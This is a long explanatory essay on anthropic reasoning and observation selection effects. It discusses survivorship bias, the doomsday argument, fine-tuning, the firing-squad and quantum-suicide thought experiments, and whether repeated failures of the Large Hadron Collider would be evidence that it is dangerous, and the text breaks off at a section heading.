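# Inferring Catastrophe from Patterns of Failure: Anthropic Reasoning and Observation Selection Effects

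## What is an observation selection effect, and which records of failure raise the problem?

An observation selection effect is a bias or limit in evidence that arises because some outcomes would have left nobody to observe them. Anthropic reasoning treats the fact that one exists, or exists at a certain place and time, as evidence. Philosophers and cosmologists developed it largely to deal with such effects. It bears on risk because people often estimate the chance of a catastrophe from a record of failures that did not cause one, and for some catastrophes only survivors could read that record.

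If a particle collider broke before its planned runs enough times, someone might infer that it would be deadly if it worked, since the survivors of a deadly collider could remember only failures. A survivor may well doubt this, because a bad connection can stop a harmless machine as easily as a deadly one. The example is based on the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's new machine, which was stopped by a helium leak in September 2008. Scientific American's *Hobbled LHC shuttered for repairs; 'No big deal' say scientists* gave a faulty electrical connection between two magnets as the likely cause. Some people had feared that the collisions would destroy the Earth, and Yudkowsky (2008), in *How Many LHC Failures Is Too Many?*, asked how many failures it would take before one began to see them as a sign of that danger.

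The history of nuclear weapons includes near misses, incidents that could have led to catastrophe but did not. Sandberg describes several in *Observer selection effects*, a set of lecture notes from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. On 9 November 1979, someone mistakenly loaded a training tape into the computer that ran the American early-warning programme. On 26 September 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov broke protocol and kept a false alarm from escalating. No war followed. A large nuclear war would have killed, or prevented the birth of, many of the people who might now infer from its absence that the safeguards are good.

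The geological past contains no event that ended all complex life, and Sandberg notes that our ancestors survived at least five major mass extinctions. This record may be weak evidence that asteroids and supervolcanoes seldom kill everything, because a planet where one of them had done so would have no geologists to study it. Some authors hold that survivors' records understate such dangers for this reason, and they call this tendency the anthropic shadow.

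### Missing aircraft and missing observers

Selection bias can arise in any field, whenever the method of collecting data leaves out part of what is being studied and that part differs from the rest. Survivorship bias is selection bias in which the missing cases are those that did not survive. During the Second World War, analysts counted the bullet holes in returning aircraft to decide where to add armour. The statistician Abraham Wald advised them to put it where the returning planes had no holes, because planes hit in those places had not come back.

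Wald was an outside observer, meaning someone who knows the facts about a history but whose existence did not depend on how it went. The air force knew that planes were missing, and Wald would have been at his desk whether they returned or not. Bostrom (2002), in *Anthropic Bias*, makes the same point with an older story from Francis Bacon. A man in a temple looks at pictures of people who made vows to the gods and escaped shipwreck, and asks where the pictures are of those who drowned after their vows. Bostrom does not count this as an observation selection effect either, since people on shore could have noticed that the sailors were missing. His test is whether one needs a theory of observation selection effects to model the case. The test is a little circular, but the example of the people on shore makes the distinction clear enough. An extinction-level event is one that leaves no observers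 and lets none arise afterwards, so nobody is left to notice the loss.

Bostrom's own example is the evolution of intelligent life. If there are enough planets for intelligent life to evolve somewhere, we cannot infer from its evolution on Earth whether it evolves on most Earth-like planets or on only one in a billion. In either case, anyone who asks the question will come from a planet where it evolved, so the observation is equally probable under both hypotheses.

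More observations of the same sort would not help either. If we could question every intelligent species in the universe, each would report that intelligent life had evolved on its home planet. We would still not know how often that happens unless we also knew how many species had answered or how many planets there were. The proviso about enough planets matters, though, because if a hypothesis makes intelligent life so improbable that it would most likely have appeared nowhere, our existence counts against that hypothesis.

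Sandberg defines the effect more loosely, as a correlation between some property of a thing and the observer's existence. On this definition, the effect comes in degrees. A nuclear war that left a tenth of humanity alive would reduce the number of later observers without eliminating them, so it would distort observers' picture of history less than extinction would.

### Where the reasoning comes from

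Scientists used this kind of argument before it had a name. Bostrom finds perhaps the first scientific case in Ludwig Boltzmann's 1897 attempt to explain why time has a direction, which he considers a failure. He finds a more successful case in the work of the physicist R. H. Dicke, who in 1961 explained away some apparent coincidences between physical constants that had led Eddington and Dirac to look for new physics. The cosmologist Brandon Carter coined the term "anthropic principle" in 1974. His weak version requires scientists to allow for the fact that our place in the universe must be one where observers can exist. Carter came to regret the word "anthropic" because the reasoning applies to observers of any kind, not just humans. Others copied the term, and Bostrom counts more than thirty anthropic principles, some of which have little to do with selection effects.

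Carter also devised the doomsday argument, which concerns how long humanity will last, but he never published on it. The philosopher John Leslie took it up in print and developed it at length in *The End of the World* (1996). The astrophysicist Richard Gott arrived at a version independently. In his 2002 book, Bostrom tried to replace the many principles with a general method for reasoning about evidence that only an observer in a suitable position could have. Most of the vocabulary below comes from that book.

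### Bayes' rule in odds form

To say how far a piece of evidence should change an opinion, one needs Bayes' rule. Its most convenient form compares two hypotheses by their odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior is the probability someone gives a hypothesis before considering the evidence, and the posterior is the probability they give it afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other.

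Suppose a fair coin flip determines whether a bag holds ten balls, numbered 1 to 10, or a hundred, numbered 1 to 100. The prior odds are 1 to 1. You draw a ball without looking, and it is number 7. The chance of drawing that ball is 1/10 from the small set and 1/100 from the large one, so the likelihood ratio is 10 in favour of the small set. The posterior odds are therefore 10 to 1, so the probability that the bag holds ten balls is 10/11, or about 91%.

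The prior matters as much as the evidence. If you had started with good reason to put the odds of the small set at 1 to 1,000, the same draw would have raised them only to 1 to 100. Evidence that is equally probable on both hypotheses, such as the fact that the ball is round, has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't change the odds. Disputes about survivors' records are mostly disputes about this ratio. "Humanity survived" and "I find myself among the survivors" can have very different probabilities on the same hypothesis, even though they sound like the same evidence.

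### Treating oneself as a random draw

We therefore need a rule for the probability of finding oneself in a particular position. Bostrom starts with a prison of a hundred cells, ninety of them blue on the outside and ten red. Each cell holds one prisoner, who knows these numbers but cannot see the colour of his own cell. Most people say he should believe with 90% probability that he is in a blue cell. If every prisoner bets on blue, ninety of them win, whereas an average of fifty would win if each chose a colour by tossing a coin. The answer holds even if nobody assigned the cells by lot and the prisoners have been there since birth, so long as they know nothing about how they got there that hints at the colour.

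The general rule, called the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), is to reason as if you were drawn at random from a set of observers in the actual world, known as your reference class. *A Primer on the Doomsday Argument* extends the rule to cases where the number of observers is uncertain. In one example, a coin toss decides whether ten people or a hundred come into existence, each in a numbered cubicle, and you find yourself in number 7. Under SSA, you are like the ball drawn from the bag, and you should be about 91% confident that there are only ten people.

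Bostrom also wants such a rule for a reason from cosmology. In a large enough universe, almost any observation gets made somewhere, if only by a brain that forms by chance and has false experiences. The statement "somebody makes this observation" is then certain on every theory of a very large universe. If that were our only evidence, no observation could favour one such theory over another. Yet astronomers do test these theories, and Bostrom thinks they can because their evidence is the stronger statement "we make this observation", whose probability under SSA differs from theory to theory.

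SSA leaves open who belongs in the reference class. This makes no difference if every hypothesis under consideration implies the same number of observers, but it can matter when the numbers differ. In another of Bostrom's examples, a fair coin is tossed, and a man appears in Room 1 whatever the result. If the coin lands heads, something else appears in Room 2. You learn that you are the man in Room 1. If the something else would have been a second man, heads gave you only an even chance of being in Room 1, while tails made it certain, so your probability for heads falls to one third. If it would have been a rock, your probability stays at one half, because you could not have been a rock. Chimpanzees and Neanderthals fall somewhere between a man and a rock, and so perhaps do people who have never thought about the question.

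### The doomsday argument

The main rival of SSA is the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), under which you should give more weight to a possible world the more observers like you it contains. Bostrom named it, although he rejects it. Its rationale is that a world with more observers offered more chances for you to exist, so your existence is evidence for such a world.

The doomsday argument shows how far apart the two assumptions can lie. Suppose that the total number of humans who will ever live is either one billion or one trillion, that both totals are equally probable at the outset, and that you know your place in the order of birth. You are, say, human number 600 million. As *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe* explains, SSA enters the argument at this point: the chance of having a particular birth rank is one divided by the number of observers. That is one in a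 billion if the total is a billion, and one in a trillion if it is a trillion. The likelihood ratio is 1,000, and the odds of the smaller total against the larger become

1:1 × 1,000 = 1,000:1

You should be 99.9% sure that humanity will end before another 400 million people have been born.

With SIA the same evidence meets a different prior. The larger world contains a thousand times as many observers, so before you learn your birth rank the odds already stand at 1,000 to 1 in its favour. The birth rank then pulls just as hard the other way:

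1:1,000 × 1,000 = 1:1

The two shifts cancel whatever the numbers are, leaving you with the probabilities you had before you thought about observers.

Actual birth ranks are higher, but the argument still applies to anyone who accepts SSA. The *Primer* puts ours at about 60 billion and compares an early doom, after 200 billion humans, with a late one, after 200 trillion. It gives the early doom a prior of 5%, based on ordinary estimates of threats such as war and disease. The likelihood ratio is again 1,000, so Bayes' rule raises the probability of early doom from 5% to about 98%.

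Few people accept this on first hearing, and many of them are attracted to SIA because it avoids the problem. *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* argues that any view other than SIA must accept the doomsday argument, along with some stranger conclusions. But SIA has an implausible implication of its own, which the Presumptuous Philosopher thought experiment illustrates. Two theories of the universe fit the astronomical data equally well, and one of them implies a trillion times as many observers who might be us. A philosopher who adopts SIA tells the astronomers they needn't run the experiment that would decide between the theories, because the more populous one is a trillion times more probable. Bostrom thinks this is unacceptable. He keeps a refined form of SSA and holds that the doomsday argument is inconclusive, because the right reference class may vary with the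 observer's situation. Sandberg reports no consensus on what, if anything, is wrong with the doomsday argument.

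## Is survival evidence if we could not have observed anything else?

Every intelligent species finds intelligent life on its own home planet. This example, from Bostrom, suggests that an observation favours no hypothesis over any other if every possible observer was bound to make it. By the same principle, our survival is no evidence of safety, because we could not have found our own extinction in the past, however dangerous the world had been.

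Suppose humanity had a 99% chance of surviving until now if the world is safe, and a 1% chance if it is dangerous. Its survival then favours the safe world by a likelihood ratio of 99. But if we first take it as given that humans are here to ask the question, survival is certain on both hypotheses and the ratio is 1. The two calculations differ only in their background, meaning the facts we take as given before working out the probabilities, and the dispute is about when our own existence belongs in that background.

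### Eddington's fishing net

The usual argument for putting it there comes from a story about fishing. In *The Philosophy of Physical Science* (1939), the astronomer Arthur Eddington imagined a scientist who studies sea life with a net, catches no small creatures, and concludes that the sea has none. In Thomas's version, from *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), Sarah fishes a pond with a net that has six-inch holes and catches only fish longer than six inches.

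Suppose she catches ten and compares two hypotheses, that all the fish in the pond are that long and that half of them are. Small fish swim through the holes in her net, so any ten fish she catches will be long. Her catch therefore has a probability of 1 on both hypotheses and is not evidence about whether the pond has small fish. If she forgot about the holes, she would put the probability at 1 on the first hypothesis and 1 in 1,024 on the second, and she would become confident that the pond had no small fish.

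The philosopher Elliott Sober used the net example against the fine-tuning argument for the existence of God, which he examines in *The Design Argument* (Sober 2018). The argument begins with the fact that life could not exist if the constants in the laws of physics differed more than a little from their actual values. Its supporters hold that a designer would make values that allow life likely, while chance would make them very unlikely. Sober objected that we could not have observed any other values, just as Sarah could not have caught a small fish. On his view, we have to condition both likelihoods on the observation being possible, which makes them equal.

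### The prisoner whom every marksman missed

John Leslie's firing squad is the standard counterexample. Fifty marksmen fire at a prisoner, and all of them miss. Although the prisoner could not have observed his own death, his survival still gives him good reason to suspect that the marksmen meant to miss.

Suppose that a marksman who is trying to kill misses one time in ten, independently of the others. The chance that all fifty miss is then 1 in 10⁵⁰, whereas a plot to spare the prisoner makes it nearly certain. Even if he had thought the odds against a plot were a million to one, they become

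1:10⁶ × 10⁵⁰ = 10⁴⁴:1

in favour of a plot. If he takes his survival as given, however, the likelihood ratio is 1. He walks away still thinking it a million to one that the marksmen were trying to kill him. A bystander who saw the same thing would be all but certain of a plot, and the two would have to go on disagreeing after they had told each other everything they knew.

Sober at first accepted this result and held that the prisoner's evidence, unlike the bystander's, suffers from an observation selection effect. Jonathan Weisberg (2005), in *Firing squads and fine-tuning*, replied that this view forces Sober to reject plainly correct inferences in everyday cases. He attributed the mistake to confusion about what a person should treat as background when working out likelihoods.

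The two stories differ because Sarah can take the size of the holes as given. It was settled before she fished and did not depend on the fish. The prisoner's survival, however, is a result of the shots he is trying to explain. If he treats it as background, he assumes the thing whose probability he wanted to compare under different explanations. Any evidence can be made worthless this way. For example, if a detective takes it as given that the butler's fingerprints are on the safe, the fingerprints no longer count against the butler.

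In a 2009 article, Sober gave a different answer, based on timing. The prisoner was alive before the marksmen fired, and that did not settle whether he would be alive afterwards. He can therefore reason from what he knew beforehand and treat his survival as new information. The fine-tuning argument has no such earlier moment, because it assumes that the constants never change. Anyone alive at any time already lives under constants that permit life, so they learn nothing new when the constants stay the same. Sober allows that if the constants could switch from moment to moment between values that permit life and values that don't, the case for design over that kind of chance might be better.

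Sober's later answer is right about the prisoner, but it makes too much depend on his having been alive at the time. Suppose he later has a daughter, who reads about the execution in the prison records. She has the same reason as he does to suspect a plot. Yet she did not exist before the shots and never would have existed if one of them had hit, so she could never have wondered beforehand whether her father would survive. The same goes for people born after a nuclear near miss. If Sober's later answer were complete, the events of 1983 could be evidence about nuclear risk for people who lived through them but not for people born later.

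Weisberg concludes that no observation selection effect makes fine-tuning uninformative either. This removes one objection to the design argument, but the argument still needs some account of how likely a designer would be to choose these constants.

### The total evidence

The net and the firing squad seem to support opposite rules, one for taking the conditions of observation as given and one against. Thomas avoids having to choose by asking what each person's evidence supports when none of it is left out. Sarah knows two things: that her net has large holes and that it caught only large fish. For any hypothesis H about the pond,

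P(holes and catch | H) = P(holes | H) × P(catch | holes, H)

The last term is 1 whatever lives in the pond, because no other catch was possible, so only the probability of the holes can favor one hypothesis over another. In the ordinary story, whoever made the net knew nothing about this pond, so the holes are equally probable under every hypothesis and Sarah learns nothing about small fish.

Thomas then changes the story so that someone carefully designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, and Sarah knows this. A designer with that aim would be unlikely to leave six-inch holes if the pond had small fish. If he would use such a net 90% of the time for a pond without small fish, and 1% of the time, by mistake, for a pond with them, the holes alone favour a pond without small fish by 90 to 1. Sarah has this evidence before she puts the net in the water. She could not have caught a small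 fish in either story, so this cannot explain why her evidence is strong in one and worthless in the other.

The impossibility of catching small fish also doesn't by itself make the original catch worthless as evidence. If Sarah knew that her net had holes but had no idea of their size, a catch of only large fish would be some evidence against there being small ones. She can discount the catch only if she knows that the holes are six inches wide.

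Thomas treats survivorship bias in the same way. David finds ten people aged 100 who follow a Mediterranean diet, and notes that none of them has ever had a fatal heart attack. This is no evidence that the diet is good for the heart, since he looked for centenarians and would presumably have found some even if the diet were bad. Now suppose instead that he picked ten people at random when they were young, and that all of them lived to 100. If 2% of people normally live that long and the diet would raise the figure to 4%, this result is 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times more probable if the diet works. In both cases everyone in the group is 100 and so cannot have died of a heart attack, but the strength of the evidence differs because David selected the groups differently.

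Humanity's survival has the same two parts. Given that we are here, the absence of an extinction-level event in our past adds no information. But our being here may have been much less probable in a dangerous world than in a safe one. We resemble the people David recruited at 100 only if something selected a planet that had survived and put us on it. Thomas thinks that nothing did, and that a long past without extinction is good evidence of a low risk. We may have been bound to find such a past, but only because of natural facts about what observers need. We had to learn those facts from biology and geology, and we can reason from them as from any other discovery.

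This seems right about the net and firing squad cases. It does not settle every case, because it requires a probability for "we are here" under each hypothesis, and people who disagree about how to treat themselves as a random draw will disagree about that probability.

### An hour in the sealed box

Another thought experiment, often called quantum suicide, compares the survivor's perspective with an outside observer's. You sit in a sealed box beside a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute. If the atom decays, a device releases poison that kills you. You survive for an hour and then walk out.

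The atom had a one in two chance of lasting each minute, so your chance of surviving was 2⁻⁶⁰, or about one in a billion billion. The physicists waiting outside would reject the description of the set-up rather than conclude that they had seen something so improbable. Perhaps the detector was broken, or a wire had come loose. If they had thought the odds against any such fault were a million to one, your survival would shift the odds to about a trillion to one in favour.

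Suppose you disagree with the physicists because you could not have observed anything but your survival. You would then still think it a million to one that the box worked properly. This disagreement can be tested. Suppose someone puts a fresh atom in the box, connects the same unrepaired device to a lamp instead of the poison, and waits ten minutes. If the box works as described, the lamp has a 99.9% chance of lighting. You would bet heavily that it will light and the physicists would bet heavily that it won't, although you all know the same things about the box.

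Comparing yourself only with other survivors does not help. Suppose one box in a million is faulty, and people go through the experiment a billion billion times. About a thousand billion of them survive because their box is faulty, and about one survives because the atom happened not to decay. Almost every survivor who believes their box works is therefore wrong.

That comparison does rely on faulty and working boxes existing side by side. The survivor has more room to disagree about a hypothesis that is true everywhere or nowhere, such as that atoms of this kind have a half-life of a thousand years. Survivors under one law of physics never coexist with survivors under the other, so there is no single population in which to count both. Someone who counts only survivors as possible versions of herself could consistently say that she was certain to find herself alive under either law. But physicists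 beside her who had just watched the same atom could not make that argument, and the lamp would soon show whether she or they were right.

A working box is a very poor explanation of your survival, even on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. Some people think that interpretation makes survival unsurprising, because every possible outcome happens on some branch of reality, so you were bound to walk out on one of them. But the physicists were also bound to see you walk out on some branch. If that made the result unsurprising, nobody could test the theory, which is the problem Bostrom raised about very large universes. Physicists test the theory by the weights it gives to the branches, and if the box works, this branch has a weight of one in a billion billion.

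### Does surviving show that there are many worlds?

If my survival was so improbable, it may also be evidence for "many worlds", meaning that many copies or analogues of our history exist, whether as quantum branches or as distant planets. Most of them would have left no observers.

In *The Inverse Gambler's Fallacy*, Ian Hacking (1987) argued that some reasoning of this kind is a mistake. The ordinary gambler's fallacy is to think that a double six is due because none has come up for a while. In Hacking's inverse version, someone walks into a room, sees a pair of dice land on double six, and concludes that the players have probably been rolling for a long time. But the chance of a double six on this roll is 1/36 whether it is the first roll or the fiftieth, so the likelihood ratio is 1.

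The fallacy is tempting because a similar statement, "some roll was a double six", would be evidence that the dice had been rolled many times. The chance of at least one double six is about 76% in fifty rolls and less than 3% in a single roll, a ratio of about 27. The visitor has substituted this statement for "this roll was a double six", and so ignores part of his evidence. Hacking thought that people make the same substitution when they infer from fine-tuning that our universe is one of a long series, each with its own constants. He did not apply this criticism to the view that every possible universe exists, because that view implies that one like ours exists.

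Leslie replied that we are less like the visitor than like someone waiting outside whom the players call in only when they roll a double six, because we could not have observed a universe without life. For the person waiting, being called in is evidence of many rolls, since it had a 1/36 chance of happening if there was only one roll and a 76% chance if there were fifty.

In this reply, a person waiting outside gets in if any of the rolls is a double six. Roger White's *Fine-Tuning and Multiple Universes* (2000) objects that we were not disembodied spirits waiting for some universe to become fit to live in. White compares us to Jane, a sleeper who wakes only if her partner rolls a double six. There may be other sleepers, each with their own partner. When Jane wakes, she learns that her partner rolled a double six, which had a 1/36 chance however many others were rolling. So she has no evidence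 of other sleepers, even though she could not have observed any other result.

White's opponents question whether our universe would have existed regardless of how many universes formed. If only one had formed, they argue, it might have been a different one, and we would not have existed. More universes mean more chances that ours is among them, so our existence favours the larger number. This is in effect an appeal to SIA, and it proves more than they need. If a thousand universes make it a thousand times more probable that ours exists, our existence favours the thousand by that factor whether or not the constants needed any fine-tuning, so the argument does not depend on life being improbable.

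Another reply treats the existence of life somewhere as the evidence. A single universe would probably have been barren, so the existence of any observers favours many universes. White answers that we know something more specific, that this universe has observers, and that we should use that fact instead. His critics doubt that we can pick out "this universe" except as the one we live in, in which case it was bound to contain life.

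The critics have a point about universes, but it is harder to make about catastrophes on Earth. The Earth would have been here whether or not its inhabitants survived the last century, and we can refer to it without mentioning survivors. Suppose that, under the dangerous hypothesis, the inhabitants of each planet have a 1% chance of surviving until now. With a thousand such planets, the inhabitants of at least one will almost certainly survive, but the chance that the Earth's inhabitants do is still 1%. On White's reasoning, our survival therefore counts equally strongly against the dangerous hypothesis however many planets it includes.

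### The same puzzles with balls and marbles

Most of these examples use dice or fish, which raises the question of what observers contribute. Burock (2025) argues in the preprint *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning* that they contribute nothing. He starts with Leslie's story of an experiment that gives emeralds to three people in one century and five thousand in another. If you have an emerald and don't know which century you are in, you should bet that you are in the larger group, which has a probability of 5,000/5,003. Burock then replaces the people with green balls, three in one group and five thousand in another. If you hold one of the balls and know nothing about how you got it, the answer is the same.

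On his account, such cases are difficult because nobody has specified how the selection took place. This problem also arises in statistics when no observers are involved. In Bertrand's paradox, someone draws a chord of a circle at random, and we want the chance that it is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle. The answer is a third, a half or a quarter, depending on what "at random" means.

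Statisticians also have an established way to handle samples that favour large groups. Suppose that the gaps between buses are 8 or 16 minutes, equally often, and that you arrive at a random time. You are twice as likely to arrive in a long gap as in a short one, so your average wait is 6 minutes 40 seconds, which is longer than half the average gap (6 minutes). To correct for this, they multiply the frequency of each size by the size and rescale the results to add up to 1. Burock points out that SIA is the same correction applied to possible worlds, with the number of observers as the size.

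Whether the correction is right depends on how the sample was taken. Suppose one box holds a single marble and another holds a hundred. If someone mixes all the marbles and shows you one, the probability that it came from the fuller box is 100/101. If they instead pick a box by tossing a coin and show you a marble from it, the probability is one half, because you were going to see a marble whichever box they picked. Burock holds that rival theories of the universe are like the coin-toss case, because only one universe is actual and you were guaranteed to find yourself in it. He therefore thinks that SIA should not be used to compare them, and that "I observe myself" cannot favour one theory over another.

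The distinction is useful, but the guarantee needs an argument, because defenders of SIA deny that you were certain to exist whichever theory was true. Burock answers that it is reasonable to regard the actual universe as settled. But a coin that has already landed under a cup is also settled, and one can still have evidence about which side is up. Burock's own test is to ask what the set-up made certain and what it left to chance. In the firing squad and the sealed box, survival was clearly not guaranteed, so by that test the survivor in each case has learned something.

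Burock also argues that observers with indistinguishable experiences cannot count as separate outcomes, any more than a thousand indistinguishable marbles can. This argument is much less convincing, because if an urn holds 999 identical black marbles and one white one, a random draw will be black 99.9% of the time, whether or not anyone can tell the black ones apart.

Burock's larger aim is to force a choice, described in his abstract, between treating observers as metaphysically special and having no reason to prefer them to any other physical pattern. If observers are conscious subjects that physics cannot describe, then no physical theory gives a probability for "I observe this". If they are physical systems, there is no more reason to count them than to count ants. This is a serious challenge for much of cosmology, since nobody can derive the number of conscious beings from the constants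 of physics. Survival on Earth is an easier case. It is an ordinary physical fact that the prisoner is breathing, or that the planet still has people on it, and the probability of that fact on each hypothesis does not depend on what consciousness is.

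## If a machine keeps failing before it can run, does that show it would have destroyed the world?

Many people online explained the Large Hadron Collider's breakdown by saying that if it had worked, it would have made a black hole or something just as deadly, and nobody would be here to talk about it. This led Yudkowsky to ask whether ten, twenty or fifty failures would be enough to take the explanation seriously. He included Congress's 1993 cancellation of an American collider, the Superconducting Super Collider, among the failures.

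He asked the question to help people find out how small their prior is. He had learned the exercise from the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who asked how many heads in a row you would need to see before believing that a coin is fixed. For someone with no suspicion at the start, two should be too few and a hundred more than enough. If a fixed coin always lands heads, each head doubles the odds that this one is fixed, and twenty heads multiply them by about a million. So if you would need twenty heads to think the coin is as likely to be fixed as fair, you must have started with odds of about a million to one against its being fixed.

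Few people can tell by introspection whether they think something has a one-in-a-million or a one-in-a-billion chance of being true. It may be easier for them to imagine a run of evidence and notice when it would convince them. Years later, a reader asked whether everyone in the discussion had really thought the collider might destroy the world. Yudkowsky answered that the risk was infinitesimal, and that the idea was to estimate it roughly by asking how much imaginary evidence would change one's mind.

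In *Seq Rerun How Many LHC Failures Is Too Many*, a later discussion of the post, one reader still complained that the question singled out an exotic explanation and passed over many more likely ones. Another replied that this is a mistake only if one gives the exotic explanation too high a probability. People had done that after a single breakdown, and Yudkowsky was asking how many breakdowns would justify a probability that high.

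### Thirteen failures, or thirty

A failed attempt is a try at running the machine that stops before the possibly dangerous step. Z. M. Davis, commenting on Yudkowsky's post, worked out how many it would take. Davis began with odds of a billion to one against the collider being deadly. If it is safe, each attempt has perhaps a 1/5 chance of failing, because the equipment is delicate. If it is deadly, anyone who is still alive to remember an attempt will remember a failure, so the probability of observing one is close to 1. Each failure is then five times more probable if the machine is deadly, and thirteen of them give

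1:10⁹ × 5¹³ ≈ 1.2:1

in favour of danger. After twelve failures the odds would still be about four to one against.

The answer depends heavily on how often a safe machine would fail. If the chance were 1/2 instead of 1/5, it would take thirty failures to pass even odds, and if it were 9/10 it would take 197. The failures also have to be independent. If one bad batch of wiring caused all thirteen, they would be little more evidence than a single failure. Sandberg calculated that he would start to believe in the danger after about thirty clear, uncorrelated mishaps. His figure allows for some chance of foul play, which could also keep a harmless machine from running.

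The prior matters less than one might expect, because each failure multiplies the odds. Before the collider started, newspapers quoted official estimates of the danger, such as a 1 in 50 million chance that it would destroy the Earth by creating a particle called a strangelet. On Davis's other assumptions, twelve failures would overcome that prior. But *These are not the probabilities you are looking for*, a post on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics, objected to using such figures as the probability of disaster. They assume that the theory behind them is correct and that nobody has made a mistake in the calculation. A prior has to allow for both kinds of error, which may be far more probable than 1 in 50 million.

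Sandberg thought that at least one scientific argument in a thousand contains a serious mistake. He considered it overconfident to put the probability of an unlikely event much below 1 in 1,000 without further evidence, although he allowed that knowledge of physics and cosmic rays could justify a smaller prior for the collider. If someone started at odds of a thousand to one against danger, five failures would be enough to make danger more likely than not by Davis's calculation.

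### Yudkowsky's own answers

Yudkowsky tried to answer his question in a follow-up post, *Horrible LHC Inconsistency*, and found that his opinions were inconsistent. He thought one in a million was too high a probability that the collider would destroy the world, since he would much rather run the collider than press a button with a known one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. But he did not think he could make a million statements with as much authority as "the collider will not destroy the world" and be wrong only about once.

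A commenter pointed out that this would let someone exploit him by repeatedly charging him to swap one risk for another. Given a list of a million possible catastrophes, each of which he considers less probable than one in a million, he would rather accept any particular one than press the button, yet he would rather press the button than accept one drawn at random.

His answer about failures gave a third result. He imagined that a quantum coin decided whether the collider worked, with a 50% chance of failure each time. He suspected that after twenty failures in a row, he would feel a strong urge to bet on a twenty-first. By Davis's method, twenty such failures multiply the odds of catastrophe by about a million, so this urge suggests a prior of very roughly one in a million. He had just called that figure too high, and he did not know which of his opinions to give up. He remained sure that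 stopping the collider was not worth the money or political effort.

One reader showed that it is easy to make a million statements with about one error. You can divide a file of random bits into blocks of twenty and say of each block that it does not match a particular sequence chosen in advance. Each statement has a 1 in 1,048,576 chance of being false. This answers the general doubt about whether anyone can be so confident, but it does not help much with the collider. We know how random bits behave, whereas the worry about the collider is partly that our physics might be wrong.

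### Why independent failures would change nothing

Another commenter on Yudkowsky's post, who signed as simon, argued that no number of failures should make anyone more afraid of the collider. Let W mean that the machine would destroy the world if it ran, and let F mean that it fails. Bayes' rule gives

P(W | F) = P(F | W) × P(W) / P(F)

If a deadly machine is as likely to fail as a safe one, then P(F | W) equals P(F), the two cancel in Bayes' theorem, and P(W | F) = P(W). The result is the same if F stands for a hundred failures in a row, as long as the whole series is equally probable on both hypotheses.

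This is easier to see with a larger prior. Suppose the machine has a 10% chance of being deadly and a 20% chance of failing, whether or not it is deadly. A thousand equally probable histories then divide among the four possible outcomes as follows.

| Outcome | Probability | Histories in 1,000 | Does anyone survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine is deadly and fails | 1/10 × 1/5 | 20 | Yes |
| Machine is deadly and runs | 1/10 × 4/5 | 80 | No |
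| Machine is safe and fails | 9/10 × 1/5 | 180 | Yes |
| Machine is safe and runs | 9/10 × 4/5 | 720 | Yes |

People see a failure in 200 of these histories, and the machine is deadly in 20 of those 200, or 10%, the same as before. Survival rules out only the second row, where the machine ran, so it cannot change the comparison between the two rows where it failed.

Benja Fallenstein gave a similar proof in the same discussion, using quantum branches. The collider breaks down on the same small fraction of branches whether it is deadly or safe. On the other branches, a deadly collider destroys the Earth and a safe one works. Someone who sees a broken collider is therefore on a branch that both hypotheses predict.

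Richard Hollerith objected that a failed collider does not guarantee survival, since a comet might kill everyone anyway. The commenter simon redid the calculation to allow for this. If w is the prior probability that the machine is deadly, and the chance of surviving all other dangers is y if it is deadly and x if it is safe, then after a failure that we survive

P(W | F and survival) = wy / (wy + (1 − w)x)

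When x and y are equal, they drop out and leave w, so other dangers matter only if their probability depends on whether the collider is deadly.

The argument assumes that W has no effect on the chance of failure. As simon acknowledged, it would not hold if, for example, some unknown law of physics both made the collisions deadly and broke the magnets. Ordinary engineering faults give no reason to expect such a connection, because the magnets fail long before any collisions occur.

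If the argument is correct, a person cannot measure her prior by imagining failures, as she can by imagining heads in Jaynes's exercise. If she says that no number of failures would persuade her that the collider is deadly, her prior need not be extremely small, because she would give the same answer if she thought the chance was 10%. To measure her prior, she would have to imagine evidence that is more probable if the collider is deadly, such as a discovery that stars exposed to similar collisions in nature tend to disappear.

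### How survival cancels the failures

Davis was right that failures are five times more common among survivors if the machine is deadly. In the table, all 20 surviving histories with a deadly machine contain a failure, compared with 180 of the 900 with a safe one. But Davis multiplied the wrong number by five.

Someone who knows only that she is alive after the attempt is in one of 920 histories, of which 20 have a deadly machine. Her survival has already lowered the probability of danger from 10% to about 2%. When she then learns that the machine failed, the probability goes back up to 10%. In odds, the two steps are

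1:9 × 1/5 × 5 = 1:9

Davis left out the factor of 1/5, which would give odds of 5:9, or a probability of about 36%. Each further attempt multiplies the odds by 1/5 for survival and by 5 for the failure. Over thirteen attempts, each of these effects reaches a factor of 1.2 billion, and they cancel, so the odds don't change.

Yudkowsky left out the factor on purpose. If S means that we survive, he held that P(W | S) = P(W), since on his view of anthropic reasoning one is never surprised by one's own survival. In his example, danger has an initial probability of 50% and survival is certain from the survivor's point of view. A failure has a probability of 100% among survivors if the machine is deadly and 1% if it is safe. These figures make danger about 99% probable after one failure. (His comment gives the result as about 1%, apparently the probability of safety by mistake.)

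He agreed that we could learn nothing from failures if dangerous and safe universes existed side by side, because a long run of failures would be equally common in both, as in the table. But he was comparing possible sets of physical laws, only one of which is actual, and he took survival for granted under each. The survivor in the sealed box could reason the same way when the hypothesis was true everywhere or nowhere. Whether she should depends on how she ought to treat herself as an observer.

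Under the follow-up post, simon pointed out that if P(W | S) = P(W), Bayes' rule also gives P(S | W) = P(S), meaning that a deadly machine leaves our chance of survival unchanged. In that case there seems to be no reason to fear one. Yudkowsky replied that we need not base decisions on the probability of having an experience. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a computer will copy you, and every copy gets a cookie. You can be certain of getting a cookie either way, but an onlooker might value the outcome with two cookies twice as much.

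This reply distinguishes "I will find myself alive" from "the Earth will survive". But we also know that the second statement is true, and it is much less probable if the machine is deadly, so a survivor who leaves it out ignores part of her evidence.

### Failures before the collisions were due

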